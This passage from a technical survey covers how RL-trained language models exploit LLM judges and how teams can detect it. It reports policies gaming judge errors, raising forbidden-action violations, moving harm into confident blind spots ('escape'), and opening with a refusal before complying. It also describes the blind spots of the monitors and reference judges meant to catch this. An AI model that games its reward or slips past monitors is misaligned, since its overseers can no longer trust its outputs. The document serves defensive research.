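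Paired tasks are not enough to teach restraint if the reward favours ignoring the difference between them. Dong and colleagues also trained on CAPE-Bench, whose paired tasks differ only in a hidden fact that makes the requested action a violation. The objective gave the forbidden version a weight of 10% and deducted a small amount of reward for checking. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's violations in the forbidden version from 31.2% to 86.3%. Checking increases the average reward only when the deduction is smaller than the chance of harm multiplied by the penalty for harm, and here acting directly earned more on average. TAP reduced violations to zero and raised completion of the permitted version from 64.8% to 94.9%, but the agent did this by asking for permission almost every time. That is reasonable when the fact is hidden, but it would be tiresome if the request already contained the answer.

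The agent also needs a rewarded alternative to the forbidden action. When *RLVP* used penalties without a reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero on every seed. Its full method also rewards compliant steps, such as completing a required check. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that adding examples of unwanted calls worked no better than imitating good calls alone, and that none of its trained models learned to ask about ambiguous contacts on new tasks. A training set should therefore include tasks where asking is correct and rewarded, paired with versions where the request is clear and an unnecessary question is penalized slightly.

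## How can a team tell whether a judge is being exploited?

A hard gate or a heavy restraint weight increases the reward the policy can gain from each of the judge's mistakes, so a team that uses either needs to notice early if the policy starts to exploit those mistakes. The reward curve alone does not show this. The team can run low-effort checks, some to reject a bad judge before training and others to detect possible exploitation during it. But most of these checks compare the judge with another model, so they miss mistakes that both models make.

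### Can the judge separate outputs for the same prompt?

GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt. If the judge's score for a single output varies between calls as much as scores vary between outputs, the updates mostly reflect noise. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters screens for this when training models for legal, tax and news work.

The screen uses a fixed set of prompts with several outputs each. The judge scores every output several times with the same settings. Let σ²_noise be the average variance of the repeated scores for one output. Let σ²_group be the average variance between outputs for the same prompt when the judge scores each output once, as it does in training. The second variance includes the first, so subtracting the noise leaves the stable differences:

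$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}} - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

If σ²_group is 0.05 and σ²_noise is 0.04, the squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR²) is 0.25 and the SNR is 0.5, so the stable differences are half as large as the noise. When the SNR is near one, they are about equally large. When it is zero, the judge's scores are no more informative than random ones.

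Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They use it to reject judges and grading prompts but do not try to maximise it. That seems right, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would have a very high ratio. The GPT-4o judge in Su's run was also very consistent, but most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

A team can repeat the screen after every change to the judge because it requires no training and relatively few judge calls. With 100 prompts, eight outputs per prompt and five calls per output, it takes 4,000 calls.

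### Tied rewards

A perfectly consistent judge can also give GRPO little to learn from if it gives most outputs the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this with the tie rate, which is the share of output pairs in a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six of eight outputs earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%. The policy can still learn from this group because its rewards are not all equal.

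The researchers trained two small Qwen models on medical and science rubrics. The judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or a weaker 3-billion-parameter model, graded each criterion as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. They won seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one, even though ties became rarer with both, so a finer scale probably helps only if the judge can use it.

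Ratings also made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked its verdicts against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With ratings, the judge still produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points out of 100. These gains are small, but they are a good reason not to choose a judge on accuracy alone.

Many teams save money by having the judge check all the criteria in one call. In the same study, this batching raised the uniformity rate in all eight settings, lowered accuracy in seven, and led to a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the weaker judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. A team that starts batching its criteria should therefore measure ties and errors again.

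A judge's ties are easy to overlook when the reward also includes a check of whether the output works. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives every output for a prompt the same score, the combined reward ranks the outputs exactly as the check alone would. The reward can still rise in training, and the team may wrongly credit the judge with the improvement.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

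Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with human grades on a fixed set of outputs, but high agreement can come entirely from differences between prompts. If experts give most answers to easy questions a 9 and most answers to hard ones a 4, a judge that gives every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard one a 4 will agree closely with them, even though it gives all answers to the same question the same score. A better test is to have experts rank several outputs for the same prompt and compare their ranking with the judge's.

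Even a good ranking test covers only the outputs in the set, so a team also needs the exposure audit described earlier.

Expert grades are still necessary because a judge can consistently reward the wrong things. Chen and colleagues base their trust in a reward on its agreement with experts, and use the signal-to-noise screen because experts cannot regrade everything after each change.

### A protocol in four stages

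*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that starts before training and ends with a human audit. The protocol is meant for safety judges that return the probability p that a response is harmful. The policy's reward for a response to a harmful prompt is 1 − p. The paper's main judge is Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text.

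Teams often pair such a judge with a stronger model, which decides the cases where the judge's confidence, c = max(p, 1 − p), is below a threshold τ. A confident miss is a harmful response that the judge passes as safe with a confidence of at least τ, so it is never sent to the stronger model.

Before training, the team fixes the wording of the question and the threshold τ. It sets τ to the lowest value at which the confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. For Jev, τ was 0.93.

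**Offline**, the team runs the judge on responses that people have labelled, to see whether its confident errors are missed harm or false alarms. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and made no confident false alarms. A policy could therefore gain from Jev's confident errors only by producing harmful responses that Jev passes as safe. The team also adds sentences to harmful responses, such as a claim that the content is safe, and checks whether the verdict changes. None of Jev's confident verdicts changed in this test. Raising the confidence threshold τ to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger model would have had to decide 63% of all cases.

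**During training**, two reference judges score the policy's responses without affecting the reward. The team measures how much harm the training judge confidently approves in the first 50 steps and in a late window (here, steps 150 to 299). If the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero, the judge passes this stage. If it is entirely above zero, the policy has moved harm into the region where the judge is confidently wrong, which Lee and colleagues call escape, and the team needs a different judge or a different form of reward. If the interval includes zero, or if the second reference judge finds a significant increase, people must review the responses.

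In the human audit, two annotators label a sample of responses from the last 50 training steps, including many that the judge confidently passed. The team also has the stronger model grade the same responses to see whether it would have caught errors the judge missed.

Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from their results, so the protocol still needs testing on judges they did not use to develop it.

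### The share can rise while the amount falls

The training stage relies on a distinction that is easy to get wrong. Out of N responses to harmful prompts, suppose a reference judge calls H harmful, and the training judge confidently passes M of those. The share of harm that gets through is M/H, and the amount is M/N. They are related by

$$\frac{M}{N} = \frac{M}{H} \times \frac{H}{N}$$

so the amount falls whenever the overall rate of harm, H/N, falls faster than the share rises. Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses in each window:

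| Window | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| Late, concentration | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| Late, escape | 60 | 30 | 50% | 3% |

In both late windows, the share is 50% and harm has become rarer overall. With concentration, training has removed the harm that the judge recognises faster than the harm it misses, but the amount that gets past the judge has still halved. With escape, that amount has risen. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues use is also a share, so a team that tracks it should record the number of wrong credits too.

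### What the protocol found

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps under several forms of reward. Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability directly as the reward, according to Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge. The drop was significant in seven of those runs, and the other four needed an audit.

The researchers also trained Llama with a binary reward, which was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both runs with this reward met the criterion for escape. The table compares how they and one of the probability runs changed from the early window to the late one.

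| Run on Llama | Harmful responses (%) | Share passed (%) | Amount passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reward | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Binary reward, first seed | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Binary reward, second seed | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

A standard safety test would not have caught this. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the binary policies' compliance rate fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% after, which looks like a success.

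Ties may be part of the reason. With the binary reward, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the probability was the reward. But the evidence for escape comes from only two runs on one model. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and there was no significant change on those prompts when the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, was used.

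That second reference was useful when the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Passed harm did not change according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but according to gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

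Of 60 responses in the human audit that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of harmful. Lee and colleagues estimate that reference judges overstate the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. I would not rely on that figure, because the two annotators had low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21) and never both labeled a confident miss harmful.

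The audit is also limited because it samples only the end of training. It can estimate how much harm gets through but not whether that amount has grown, which is what the team needs to know about the runs that the previous stage leaves undecided. Adding a matching sample from the first 50 steps would fix this but require twice as much labelling.

### When the judge changes

Commercial judges change when the provider releases a new version. After an update, Lee and colleagues repeat the offline stage on every labelled response, check that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeat the training stage with the new version. They do not require a new human audit. If the team switches to a different judge, it has to repeat all four stages.

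They tested this when Jev went from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 labelled items cost $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30, still had no confident false alarms, and gave the same verdict as the old one on at least 98.2% of items in each dataset. The old threshold still worked, so they kept it. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration items, and more responses would have passed unchecked.

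The offline stage costs almost nothing once the labels exist. The training stage is more expensive, although each run here took only about six hours on one GPU and cost about $2 in calls to Jev. For a large model, a trial run could cost far more, and a short one would miss exploits that appear late.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Reference judges have to grade the policy's outputs at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it would write if given the rubric.

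At each checkpoint, the team puts the rubric for each of 300 test prompts into the policy's instructions and samples ten answers per prompt. It then computes how probable the policy finds each of these answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, x the prompt, C the rubric and o the answer, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

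The gap is normally negative because the policy generated these answers with the rubric. Suppose it gives their tokens a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 ≈ −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04, and the policy now writes almost as if it had the rubric.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric remain good throughout training. They did in the two runs with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the reference panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, at least 0.45 higher than the policy's ordinary answers. A policy moves towards these answers while it is learning the rubric, and presumably stops when it is learning the judge's mistakes instead.

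Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise together for most of a run will be highly correlated. The timing is more convincing, because with the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing.

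In medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping at the gap's best value gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Stopping at the training judge's highest reward gave a panel reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. The gap was therefore a better guide to when to stop, but the benefit was modest.

Measuring the gap at each checkpoint requires 3,000 sampled answers and two passes to compute their probabilities. Its main weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the rubric is any good, so a policy that fully absorbs a bad rubric will still score very well. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

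### An agent that reads the training log

A team can also look for exploitation directly in the outputs. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a bias planted in the judge. The agent had the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each training step. It had no access to the judge, the clean reward or the bonus, and nobody told it which bias to look for.

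The agent first compares early and late responses and forms a hypothesis about what has changed, such as a phrase that now ends most answers. It then measures how common that feature is at several checkpoints, narrows down when it spread, and reads high-scoring responses from that period. If the evidence doesn't support any hypothesis, the agent finishes without raising an alert.

The monitor flagged all six runs. In five of them, the better of its two versions placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference point. In the sixth, where the feature spread gradually, it was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor, which read three examples from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed three of the six runs. Giving it the scores did not help. A response that ends with a friendly blessing looks harmless by itself, and the problem shows only when nearly every response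 ends that way.

This version of the agent cost about $0.05 per run. General coding agents given the same logs also flagged every run, but some were far off on the timing. One placed the start at step 158 instead of 460.

Wang and colleagues' agent flagged all six runs it was tested on, but every run contained an exploit, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent had the complete log, including late responses in which the exploit was obvious, so the test does not show that it would have raised an alarm in time to stop the run. In the run where the policy had learned to bless its readers, the agent's two versions described the problem as padding and wordiness, so an alert is better treated as a reason to read the outputs than as a diagnosis. All the planted biases left visible traces in the wording or format, and an exploit made of plausible false claims would be harder to find this way.

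People can follow the same procedure without the agent, but it is important to sample the middle of training as well as the two ends. During development, one version compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the start of exploitation at step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

### Mistakes that the judge and the reference share

Most of these checks rely on reference judges, which often make the same mistakes as the judge they are checking. Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard each missed about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three. Using stronger models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten responses that people had labelled harmful and Jev had confidently passed. Ten cases with disputed labels are weak evidence, but they agree with the earlier results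 on panels.

A reference for checking the judge is more useful if it had no part in the training. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes agents that think while they talk and listen, and an LLM judge rated their conversations as better. The researchers then rescored every transcript with a judge from a different family than both the model that had generated the training data and the one that had supplied rewards. The advantage became a disadvantage for all seven models, and the two judges' rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The reference should also be given only what the user gets. When the original judge could read only what a user would hear, without the agents' private reasoning, most of the advantage disappeared for six of the seven models.

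When two references disagree, something needs checking, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. For the file-deletion agent, a program that compares the folder before and after the run can settle most cases. In other settings, people have to read some of the outputs, including some that every judge accepted, because a mistake that all the judges share won't appear among the flagged outputs.

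### A checklist

1. Score a fixed set of outputs several times, and reject a judge whose differences are mostly noise or whose scores are mostly tied.
2. Have experts rank several outputs for the same prompt, and compare their ranking with the judge's.
3. Fix the judge's question and threshold, find the direction of its confident errors, and measure its exposure to known exploits.
4. Choose two references that have no part in the reward, from different model families, and use code wherever it can check the result.
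5. During training, track both the share and the amount of bad output that the judge passes. If there is a rubric, track the self-internalization gap too.
6. Compare high-scoring outputs from the beginning, middle and end of training, and look for features that have spread.
7. Have people label confident passes from early and late in training, including some that every judge accepted.
8. After a version update, repeat the offline tests and the trial run. After replacing the judge, start again from the top.
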